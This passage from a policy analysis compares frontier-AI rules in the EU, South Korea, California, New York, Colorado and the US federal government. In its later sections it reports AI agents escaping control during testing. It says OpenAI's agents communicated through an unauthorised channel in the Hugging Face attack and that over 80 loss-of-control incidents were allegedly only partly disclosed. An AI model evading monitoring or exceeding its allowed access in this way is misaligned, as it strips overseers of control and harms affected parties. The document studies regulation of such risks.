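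Christoph and Iradukunda disagree less about frontier models than the rest of their arguments suggest. They differ mostly on whether the EU's requirements are specific enough to change a model, and Christoph has the better case for now. The Code lets each company write its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two signatories can build quite different models and both comply. A signatory that applied the Code worldwide would export a procedure for managing risk, along with its own judgment of how much risk to accept.

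Documents could still spread if companies found them easy to reuse. In *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, a separate article from February, Christoph (2026) described a compliance team choosing between a package for Europe alone and one that other regulators could also use. He wanted the AI Office to require a standard summary of each evaluation, listing the version tested, the testers' access, their methods and the dangers they looked for. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then decide whether the test was good enough without repeating it. Without a standard format, the team might have to prepare five packages.

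This route depends less on indivisibility than Bradford's does, because other governments would have to accept the documents. Christoph expects it to work best in countries that import AI. Countries that want their own AI industry may prefer to develop local evaluators, even if that costs more.

### What companies have done so far

The most systematic evidence comes from Tao and colleagues, who compared 74 versions of privacy policies and 115 supplementary documents up to August 2025. Only Mistral, a French company, explicitly mentioned the AI Act, in additional terms that set out the parties' responsibilities under AI laws.

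That result counts against the Brussels effect, but privacy policies are an odd place to look for it. The Act's model duties do not require companies to mention the Act to users, and those duties had only just begun to apply when the data ended. Counting mentions can also miss a law's influence. Tao and colleagues found that companies were replacing the names of particular laws with phrases such as "applicable laws" so that they could use the same text in many places. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* (2026) adds that the real test is whether people can understand when AI is being used and challenge harmful results, regardless of what company policies mention.

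Safety frameworks are more relevant, but much of their content predates the Code. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the Code's third draft with what leading companies had already adopted voluntarily. Such a comparison is needed before crediting the Code with a company's conduct, because companies also influenced the Code. In *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025) says that the organisation SaferAI co-wrote a safety framework for G42, an Emirati technology company. SaferAI also published a risk-management framework based partly on frontier developers' practice, and Campos thinks the Code has since largely improved on it.

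There is little public evidence that the Code made companies rewrite their frameworks. OpenAI's public framework is older than the Code and still lacks the forecast of future risk tiers that the Code requires. OpenAI may have included one in the version it sends to the AI Office. That would be a good example of Christoph's argument that companies write extra documents for Europe but keep the same public framework for everyone else.

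A fairer test is whether a company now does things the Code requires that it was not already doing. For example, the Code requires companies to analyse the risk of harmful manipulation, and OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion before it signed. OpenAI's public report on GPT-6.2 Astra does not show that the Code has led it to analyse this risk more thoroughly.

Incident reporting also gives no sign that OpenAI had adopted the Code's five-day deadline as a worldwide rule. OpenAI told the Commission promptly about the Hugging Face attack, but Australia waited months to hear about the Medicare breach. The comparison is imperfect, and OpenAI's record in Europe is also mixed because the RubyGems incident went unreported.

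The EU's rules are most likely to have a worldwide effect through outside testing. After SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI corrected the model itself, so customers outside the EU presumably benefited as much as those inside it. But OpenAI used outside testers before the Code existed and might well have commissioned these tests without it.

If the Code has changed worldwide practice, it has probably done so by making companies continue what they began voluntarily. That could matter a great deal if competition tempted one of them to cut its testing. This effect will be hard to observe until a signatory wants to stop but continues because of the Code.

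### How earlier predictions have fared

Siegmann and Anderljung expected a de facto effect for parts of the Act, especially for high-risk systems from large American technology companies. Their examples were medical devices, some tools for managing workers and certain legal technology. They expected less of an effect for credit scoring, where markets are more regional. Nobody can test these predictions yet, because the high-risk rules do not apply until the end of 2027 at the earliest.

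They did foresee that lawmakers might add duties for general-purpose models, which the original proposal lacked. They thought these duties could have a worldwide effect if companies found it hard to comply without fundamental changes. That condition was sensible, but the Code has not clearly met it.

Engler was more sceptical. He predicted a strong effect for AI in manufactured products, because running two production lines is expensive, though he expected foreign companies and governments to help write the technical standards. He also predicted a strong effect for international platforms such as LinkedIn, whose algorithms learn from a single worldwide network. He thought developers of local software, such as a tool that screens CVs for one employer, would follow the rules only in Europe. These predictions also cannot be tested until the high-risk rules apply.

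Engler's prediction about chatbots is easier to test. He expected websites everywhere to tell visitors they were talking to AI, because adding a notice is trivial. Siegmann and Anderljung expected only a weak effect, because it is just as easy to show the notice only to Europeans. The duty to disclose has applied since August 2026, and four months is too short to tell which prediction is right. A notice on an American website would prove little, since companies may have other reasons to disclose that a chatbot is AI.

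Almada and Radu (2024) argued in *The Brussels Side-Effect* that the Act's likely adoption as a template could undermine many of the European values that the EU's AI policy is meant to promote. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* reports that few governments have copied the Act, so this danger has been limited so far. The warning would become more relevant if companies spread the Code's procedures without any outside check on how much risk they accept.

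Siegmann and Anderljung also thought a "Washington effect" unlikely, because they did not expect the United States to pass stricter laws than the EU. They were considering legislation, whereas the June 2026 measure was an export order. Even so, Anthropic trained a filter to get that order lifted, and this is the clearest recent case of a government changing a frontier model's safeguards for customers around the world.

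## South Korea's AI Basic Act

The de jure Brussels effect depends on other governments adopting similar laws, and South Korea's AI Basic Act is the closest national counterpart so far to the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. The National Assembly passed the Act on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026, six months before the Commission could enforce the EU's rules for these models. The Act leaves most of the numbers to an Enforcement Decree, which the science ministry issued the day before the Act took effect.

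Park (2026) translates the Act's main articles and sets out the decree's thresholds in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*. He is a law professor who works with the presidential AI council and has argued against the EU's approach since 2021, so he is more dependable on the legal text than on the ministry's motives.

### Who has duties

The Act regulates "AI business operators", which are companies that develop and provide AI, and companies that use such AI to provide products or services. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that the Act also applies to foreign companies. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the decree covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market. On paper, this is a better basis than the EU's for acting when an AI agent escapes from a foreign laboratory into Korean computers. But a company that has never provided AI to anyone may not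 be an operator.

Korean lawmakers did not divide the duties between providers and deployers, so the ministry had to do it in guidelines. In Park's example, a start-up resells a developer's hiring tool to an employer, which uses it to screen applicants. The EU Act places duties on the developer and the employer and protects the applicants. Under the Korean guidelines, the employer is a "user" whom the developer and the start-up must protect, and the applicants get little protection beyond an impact assessment. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and Park thinks the statute is more naturally read as making the employer an operator.

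The Act's "high-impact" category corresponds to the EU's high-risk systems. CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, lists ten areas, including drinking water, medical devices, nuclear facilities, hiring, loans and the assessment of schoolchildren. A system in one of these areas is high-impact only if it could also significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights. Its operator must manage risks, explain results as far as technically feasible, protect users, arrange human oversight and keep records. But the operator need only "endeavor" to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights.

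Companies decide for themselves whether their systems are high-impact, and can ask the ministry to confirm. In a column in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (정, 2026), the lawyer Lee Geun-woo warns that a human signature will not help an employer that simply copies the AI's ranking of applicants. The ministry's guideline seems more lenient. According to Park, it covers hiring only when it is fully automated, and the ministry said that few current uses qualify apart from highly autonomous cars. Korea has high-impact rules almost two years before the EU's high-risk rules apply, but Korea's rules cover very little.

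The Act contains no list of banned practices.

### Safety duties for the largest systems

Article 32 is the counterpart to the EU's duties for models with systemic risk. Under Article 24 of the decree, a system must meet three conditions:

- its cumulative training compute is at least 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold;
- it uses state-of-the-art AI technology;
- its level of risk could have broad and significant effects on human life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

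In the EU, crossing the threshold creates a presumption that the company must rebut. In Korea it is only the first of three tests.

The operator of a covered system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life cycle, and must have a risk-management system that monitors and responds to safety accidents. It must send the results of both to the ministry. Article 32 leaves the details to a ministry notice. A draft described by Baker Botts required a first report within three months of confirmation and annual reports after that. It also required a report within one month of a material change or new risk, and within seven days of a serious incident. The final deadlines may differ.

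| | EU AI Act | Korean AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the safety duties cover | General-purpose models with systemic risk | Any AI system that meets the three conditions |
| Compute threshold | More than 10^25 FLOP | At least 10^26 FLOP |
| Designation below the threshold | Yes, by the Commission | No such power in Article 32 |
| Evaluation | Model evaluations, including adversarial tests | Risk assessment, with no particular test in the Act |
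| Incident reporting | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | Monitoring and response; seven days in the draft notice |
| Regulator's access | Can evaluate the model and demand access, including source code | Receives results and can investigate; Article 32 gives no access to the model |
| Maximum fine for a model provider or operator | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | KRW 30 million (about $20,000) |
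| Start of enforcement | 2 August 2026 | In force since 22 January 2026, but most investigations and fines deferred for at least a year |

The Korean wording is broader in one respect. Article 32 covers AI systems in general, so a biology model trained with enough compute could qualify even if it could not generate language. ESM3 would not qualify, because its largest version used about a hundredth of the compute in the Korean threshold.

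Evaluation is probably the most important difference in the table. A company can assess a risk by reading the literature and reasoning about its product, without trying to make the model misbehave. This may be why Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty outside the EU to evaluate models, despite Article 32.

### One model under both laws

Suppose a Californian company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and sells it as a chatbot in Europe and Korea, where it has two million users.

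In the EU, the company must meet all the duties for a model with systemic risk, starting with notification before the main training run. It must also meet the ordinary model duties and appoint an authorised representative.

In Korea, the model easily meets the first two conditions. The company might dispute the third by arguing that its safeguards keep the risk low. The Commission rejects this argument, but the Korean decree does not clearly exclude it. If the argument fails, the company must manage risks as Article 32 requires and report the results. The article does not separately require the company to use outside testers or secure the model's parameters.

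The company would also need a domestic representative in Korea. According to Park, any one of four conditions triggers this requirement: annual turnover of at least KRW 1 trillion, AI-related turnover of at least KRW 10 billion, an average of at least a million Korean users in the last quarter of the previous year, or an earlier fine under the Act. The company must also make sure users know they are dealing with AI, and it must label the chatbot's output. A logo is enough inside the chatbot, but a realistic fake image that leaves the service needs a mark people can perceive.

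If the company had used 5 × 10^25 FLOP instead, its EU duties would be the same. Korea's safety duties would no longer apply, but its rules on transparency and representatives would. If the company let only its own researchers use the model, Korean law would probably do little to constrain it, because a developer is an operator only if it "provides" AI. The ministry also excludes companies that use AI internally to develop their own products.

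A frontier developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million in the EU but only about $20,000 in Korea. The Korean ministry's power to order a company to correct or suspend a violation could matter far more, since losing two million customers there would cost the developer more than the fine.

### Little enforcement so far

According to Park, no Korean model had reached 10^26 FLOP as of about March 2026. He thought a few American models might have, citing Epoch AI's estimates of 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10^26 for GPT-4.5. Newer frontier models have very likely crossed the threshold too. But the ministry does not appear to have publicly identified any model that meets all three conditions.

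There is also no public record of a fine or a suspension order under the Act. The Ministry of Science and ICT (2025) announced a grace period for fines of at least one year, to 22 January 2027 or later. Until then, the ministry will investigate only serious matters, such as deaths or human rights abuses. Lee correctly points out that the Act's duties remain legally in force during the grace period, but a company would surely consider the delay in sanctions when deciding how much to spend on compliance.

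Foreign developers have responded mainly through their trade associations. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, asked the ministry in October 2025 not to require outside certification and to clarify its powers to investigate. BSA (2025) repeated its position in December. Another American industry group, CCIA (2025), objected to the draft rules on transparency, high-impact AI and impact assessments. Park writes that the government considered American companies' views carefully because of its alliance with the United States and possible trade disputes.

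The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* now advises companies to check compliance before they launch in Korea. There is little public evidence that any developer has changed a frontier model or withheld one from Korea because of the Act.

### What Korea borrowed

There is good evidence that South Korea copied from the EU in its rules on high-impact AI. The ministry asked for expert advice on the EU's approach immediately after the Commission proposed its Act in 2021, though Park, one of the experts, advised against following it. Korean bills used the EU's term "high-risk AI" until November 2024, when a parliamentary committee merged nineteen of them and changed the term to "high-impact", which came from a Canadian bill that later lapsed. The ministry names the EU Act as a source for its guideline on operators' duties, alongside American and Korean guidance.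 It has also promised to revise its guideline on impact assessments once the EU publishes a template.

Some similarities between the Korean and EU laws did not originate in the EU. The Korean government put a basic AI law on its agenda in December 2019, more than a year before the Commission's proposal, on the principle of allowing new technology first and regulating it later. Both laws define an AI system by its ability to infer predictions, recommendations or decisions with varying levels of autonomy, in wording that closely follows a definition by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

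Article 32 is the part of the Act that resembles the EU's duties for AI models. Park traces it to the declarations from the 2023 and 2024 AI safety summits at Bletchley and Seoul, and partly to SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed. Korea's threshold of 10^26 also matches California's. Kim Kyeong-man, a deputy minister at the science ministry, told reporters that Korea was working from "the most basic level of global consensus", as quoted in Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. His ministry presented the frontier duties as a world first, but the EU's have applied since August 2025.

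Officials have an obvious reason to speak of "consensus" rather than copying, and the EU Act was already law when the Korean committee merged the bills. NYCU, a Taiwanese university, lists safety and reporting among the provisions that resemble the EU and Canadian texts. But Article 32 lacks the features that would point most clearly to copying, namely a concept of systemic risk, a designation power and a duty to evaluate models. The Brussels effect therefore seems real for Korea's rules on high-impact uses, but weak at best for its rules on frontier AI.

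### Why the penalties are light

Korea's governing and opposition parties both wanted an AI law. Of the nineteen merged bills, five came from the ruling party, twelve from the opposition and two from both, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024). The ministry combined regulation and support for industry in a single Act so that each side had a reason to vote for it. Officials have informally implied to Park that supporting industry was the main aim, and that some regulation was included to win over activists and progressive lawmakers. Park is a critic of the ministry, but this account fits the ministry's own press release, which described the Act as "minimum necessary regulation" with a focus on promoting industry.

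The government also wants Korea to become one of the world's three leading AI powers. When the heads of several American laboratories called for slower development in September 2026, science minister Bae Kyung-hoon replied that Korea was not in a position to slow down. He argues that slowing down means something quite different for a country that is catching up than for one already ahead (안, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 "AI에 필요한 건 '속도조절'이 아니라 '속도책임'*). He also wants working "brakes" for AI's risks, but the budget suggests that safety is a lower priority than performance and infrastructure. The ministry plans to spend more than KRW 6 trillion on AI performance and infrastructure next year and less than KRW 30 billion on safety, a 224-fold difference (박, 2026, *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*).

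### Complaints from both sides

Korean civil society groups wanted an EU-style law with bans. When the ministry published its draft decree in November 2025, the groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent", while industry argued that it would hurt competitiveness, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* (2025). The National Human Rights Commission, a state body, had opposed postponing the Act. Min argues in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* that the Act is weak by design.

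Naver and Kakao, the largest Korean platforms, welcomed the Act's support for industry but worried about the duties it imposes, and start-ups complained that they were unprepared. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), by the American think tank ITIF, praises the Act's ambition but criticises its "blunt regulatory mandates".

These complaints can be reconciled, because the Act requires little of the few companies that build the most capable models and leaves many smaller ones unsure what it requires of them. 조 (2026) reports in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* that the ministry's help desk had received 461 online queries by September 2026, 212 of them about transparency. In November, a lawyer quoted by 김 (2026) in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* said that the law lacks adequate procedures for deciding who is liable when an AI system acts by itself and causes an accident.

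Lawmakers introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). One would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety, a power the EU has but Korea left out of its original Act. Another would make companies limit an AI agent's permissions in advance. The presidential AI council has separately told the ministry to prepare amendments that protect the people AI affects, not only its users, and that divide duties more clearly between developers, distributors and deployers. Both changes would bring the Korean Act closer to the EU's.

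## California, New York, Colorado and the US federal government

South Korea has safety duties for frontier AI but few companies subject to them. Most frontier AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are based in the United States, so American law can govern what they do in their laboratories as well as what they sell. No federal statute resembles the EU's Act, and the closest counterparts are state laws. California and New York have passed laws on frontier models. Colorado passed a law on high-risk uses of AI but repealed it before it took effect.

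### Who has duties in California

California's SB 53 dates from September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training such a model. If it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has further duties.

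Suppose a start-up with revenue of $50 million trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. California would require it to publish basic facts about the model on release, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But it would not need a safety framework, and the section on penalties mentions only large developers. The EU's top tier has no revenue test, so the start-up would have all the safety duties there. A laboratory that raised billions from investors but sold nothing could also avoid California's requirements for large developers.

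California also has no power to designate a dangerous model below the threshold. From 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them.

The law concerns "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute to the harm by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. This definition covers three of the four risks named in the EU's Code of Practice, but not the fourth, harmful manipulation. It also omits threats to fundamental rights.

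### Public frameworks and internal use

A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it and follow it. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces risks, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased models from theft. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Under the EU's Code, by contrast, the AI Office gets the full framework and the public may get only a summary. When the company releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can publish these in a system card like OpenAI's for GPT-6.2 Astra.

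However, SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the framework. A company that wrote a weak one and followed it would comply, whereas the AI Office can reject a weak framework as a breach of Article 55. SB 53 also gives no California authority the power to test a model or take it off the market.

California is clearly stricter than the EU on models that a company uses only internally. The EU's Act almost certainly does not cover the earlier example of a research assistant that only a company's staff in California can use, but California's SB 53 applies from the start of training, whether or not the company ever sells the model. The company's framework must address catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and must explain how the company reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively in-house. Every three months, the company must send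 California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks.

The company decides how thorough the assessments behind its quarterly summaries are, and it can choose another reasonable schedule. The summaries are also exempt from the state's public records law. Even so, a company that built AGI and used it only for its own research would have to give California some information about the danger, but might not have to report anything to the EU.

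### Reporting incidents

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The EU's Code allows between two and 15 days, depending on the harm.

What counts as an incident probably matters more than the deadline. SB 53 lists four kinds:

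- access to a model's parameters without permission, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

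In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) developed criteria for deciding which incidents governments should escalate, tried them on ten cases, and used the results to look for weaknesses in SB 53 and the EU's Act. Both laws mostly require reports only after harm has occurred, and the deception category in SB 53 is the only clear exception. This is a problem when a developer can see the danger but not its consequences. If someone steals a model, the developer may never learn what the thief did with it. Gomez and colleagues would make such a theft reportable in itself, just as countries must notify the World Health Organization of any case of smallpox.

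California's rule is weaker here than they suggest, because the definition they quote comes from the law's whistleblower chapter, which also counts property damage. For incident reports, only death or bodily injury counts. A thief could therefore copy and sell a frontier model, and no report would be required until someone was hurt. In the EU, the Code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches would probably apply.

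Gomez and colleagues also criticise both laws for assessing incidents one at a time. At the peak of the Grok scandal, users were making about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. One image might rate as a moderate harm, but millions together are a severe one, and neither law requires developers to assess them together. California's thresholds are clear but so high that a data breach causing psychological harm among 10,000 users would fall below them. The EU's phrase "serious harm to a person's health" might cover that breach, but it gives developers no measurable test. EU financial regulation offers a middle way, since banks must group computer failures that have the same cause and report them above fixed limits, such as 100,000 affected clients.

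The attack on Hugging Face shows how narrow California's definition is. Nobody died, and there is no sign of damage close to $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. OpenAI's agents communicated in ways that OpenAI had tried to prevent, and the test was designed to measure hacking skill, not to provoke deception. But lawyers could dispute whether using an unauthorised message board amounts to deceiving the developer.

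### Whistleblowers and penalties

SB 53 protects employees who warn the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that a warning contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

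These protections cover only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer without those duties who noticed agents reaching the internet would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The state would have to prove hundreds of violations to match the EU's maximum fine for a single breach by a large developer.

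### New York's version

According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), an earlier version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) tied safety incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

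The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes most of its wording from SB 53. As introduced in January, it differs in a few places, mostly by being stricter. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it occurred. Repeat violations carry penalties of up to $3 million. A new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules on reporting and publication. But the bill has no section on whistleblowers.

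New York also requires registration. New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a statement of their owners and contacts and pay a share of the office's costs. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, on top of the unpaid share. Unlike a licensing authority, the office has no express power to refuse a filing on the grounds that a model is dangerous.

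| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Revenue test for the full duties | None | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Safety framework | Full version goes to the AI Office under the Code | Published | Published |
| Models used only inside the company | Disputed | Covered | Covered |
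| First incident report | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Power to test or withdraw a model | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| In force | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

### Whether California copied the EU

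New York's bill copies California's text, even the opening claim that the state is "leading the world in artificial intelligence innovation and research," with only the state's name changed. Newsom had called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

SB 53 has no such direct link to the EU. An analysis by the California Assembly traces the bill to a June 2025 report by a group of experts, whom Newsom had convened after he vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding bill on frontier models. The California Legislature lists three American organisations as the bill's source: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Legislators could still have borrowed from the EU's Code, which the EU published in July 2025, because they did not finalise the bill until September.

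California's rules may instead have come from the developers' own safety frameworks. One of the statute's findings is that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the use and publication of such frameworks as industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently. The drafters of the EU's Code also had these frameworks to work from. A common source would explain why both sets of rules cover capability thresholds, outside assessors and protection against theft, and why California's law lacks the more distinctively European elements, such as the concept of systemic risk and the regulator's access to models. The two laws define AI in similar words, but both definitions closely follow the OECD's.

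SB 53 does not mention the EU, but this is weak evidence against EU influence, since state legislators have no particular reason to cite foreign law and the bill's drafters may well have read the Code. Still, the evidence that SB 53 and the Code drew on a common source is better than the evidence for a Brussels effect.

The law also does little to let companies reuse their European reports in California. The Office of Emergency Services can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting, but not with a foreign one, so a company that has sent a report to the AI Office must still report to California.

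### Colorado's retreat from high-risk rules

Colorado is a better test of whether the other half of the EU's Act, the high-risk rules, can spread to America. Its 2024 law was the first comprehensive state law on AI. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that it regulated "high-risk" systems and required their developers and deployers to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Deployers would have needed risk-management programmes and impact assessments. The law used similar terms to the EU's but had a narrower aim, because the EU's high-risk rules also cover safety.

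Colorado's AI law never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 but complained of its "complex compliance regime", and soon set up a group to revise it. The start date moved from February to June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape*. On 9 April 2026 xAI sued to block the law. The state's attorney general agreed not to enforce it for the time being, and a federal court issued an order to that effect. On 14 May Polis signed a replacement, which had passed the state senate by 34 to 1 and the house by 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

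Under Colorado's 2024 law, a Denver employer that used AI to rank job applicants would have had to assess the tool's impact and manage the risk of discrimination. Under the new law, the employer must tell applicants that it uses the tool. If it rejects someone, it must explain the tool's role within 30 days and let the applicant correct wrong data. The applicant can also ask for a human to reconsider the decision, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Ordinary discrimination law still applies, but the new AI law does not require anyone to test the tool for bias in advance. A rejected applicant might still be better off than under some laws that are stricter on paper, because an explanation and a second look are of practical use to them.

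Colorado made the change mostly for domestic reasons: the cost of compliance, pressure from industry and xAI's lawsuit. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) also lists federal hostility to state AI laws and the EU's own decision in May 2026 to delay its high-risk rules. The EU's political deal on the delay can hardly have prompted the Colorado bill, because legislators introduced the bill on 1 May and the EU reached its deal on 7 May. But the Commission had proposed a delay the previous November, and any influence Europe had on Colorado at that stage came from showing that even the EU found such rules hard to apply.

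The new law is due to apply from 1 January 2027, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) confirmed in *A view from DC* in late November. Enforcement may start later, because the court's order also covers any replacement law and lasts until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was still suspended in October. Even without the order, the attorney general plans to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise is not binding, and asks for at least twelve months to prepare.

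### Federal attempts to override the states

President Trump's Executive Order 14365 set up a process for discouraging, challenging and potentially overriding state AI laws. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* reports that when the government joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's 2024 law, it was apparently the government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. The Justice Department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it forced companies to prevent unintended differences in outcomes between races or sexes, while permitting some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

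The federal campaign against state AI laws continued after Colorado repealed its rules on algorithmic discrimination. In July, two months after the repeal, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported on a federal proposal that singled out those rules.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the president needs Congress to override it or a court to strike it down. The equal-protection argument would also be hard to use against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because neither deals with discrimination. Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act despite the order. However, SB 53's own terms say it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so an act of Congress could still remove the strictest American rules on internal use.

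### Early access and the White House Accord

While attacking state laws, the Trump administration increased its control over frontier models. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, nevertheless calls the result a licensing system in practice. The forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models that June and the limits on GPT-5.6 make this persuasive. A developer that refused "voluntary" access would now have to wonder whether an order would follow, so although it does not need a formal licence, it has good reason to make sure officials do not object.

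A normal licensing system, however, has published criteria, a deadline for a decision and a way to appeal. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. The current arrangement is closer to an informal veto that the government may or may not use. The government could stop a dangerous release faster than the AI Office could, but it could also stop a harmless one, or let a dangerous one through for political reasons. Outsiders would struggle to tell which had happened.

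The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026, is more like the EU's Code because its commitments are voluntary. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before they have standards to apply.

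Meta is taking part in the Accord even though it refused to sign the EU's Code. One explanation is that the Accord requires less of companies. Unlike the Code, it isn't backed by a law with binding duties and large fines. Another is that the White House can help or hurt American companies in ways that Brussels cannot. If the auditors are independent and the standards demanding, the Accord could change how these companies manage risk worldwide. That change would come from Washington's influence, and there is little sign so far that the Accord has European origins.

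### California sues OpenAI

Voluntary promises can become enforceable if a company misleads the public about keeping them. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about its safety practices. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27.

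OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July.

The two claims that Xinhua lists rest on older and more general laws than SB 53. One prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other concerns public nuisances, meaning interference with rights that a community shares. Neither requires 50 victims, a billion dollars in damage or a model on the market. Bonta can therefore avoid the question facing the Commission of whether the AI Act covers a research model that was still in testing.

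Bonta also moved faster than the Commission. His office served an investigative subpoena on 30 September and filed the suit 47 days later. The Commission had still not opened proceedings in early December, more than three months after its first requests. But this comparison slightly overstates California's lead, because a lawsuit only starts a case. Bonta must still persuade a judge, while the Commission can impose a fine itself and leave the company to appeal.

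The money at stake is hard to predict. The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalty would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which OpenAI would barely notice. If it instead counted each of a million misled customers, the same formula would give $5 billion. Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations.

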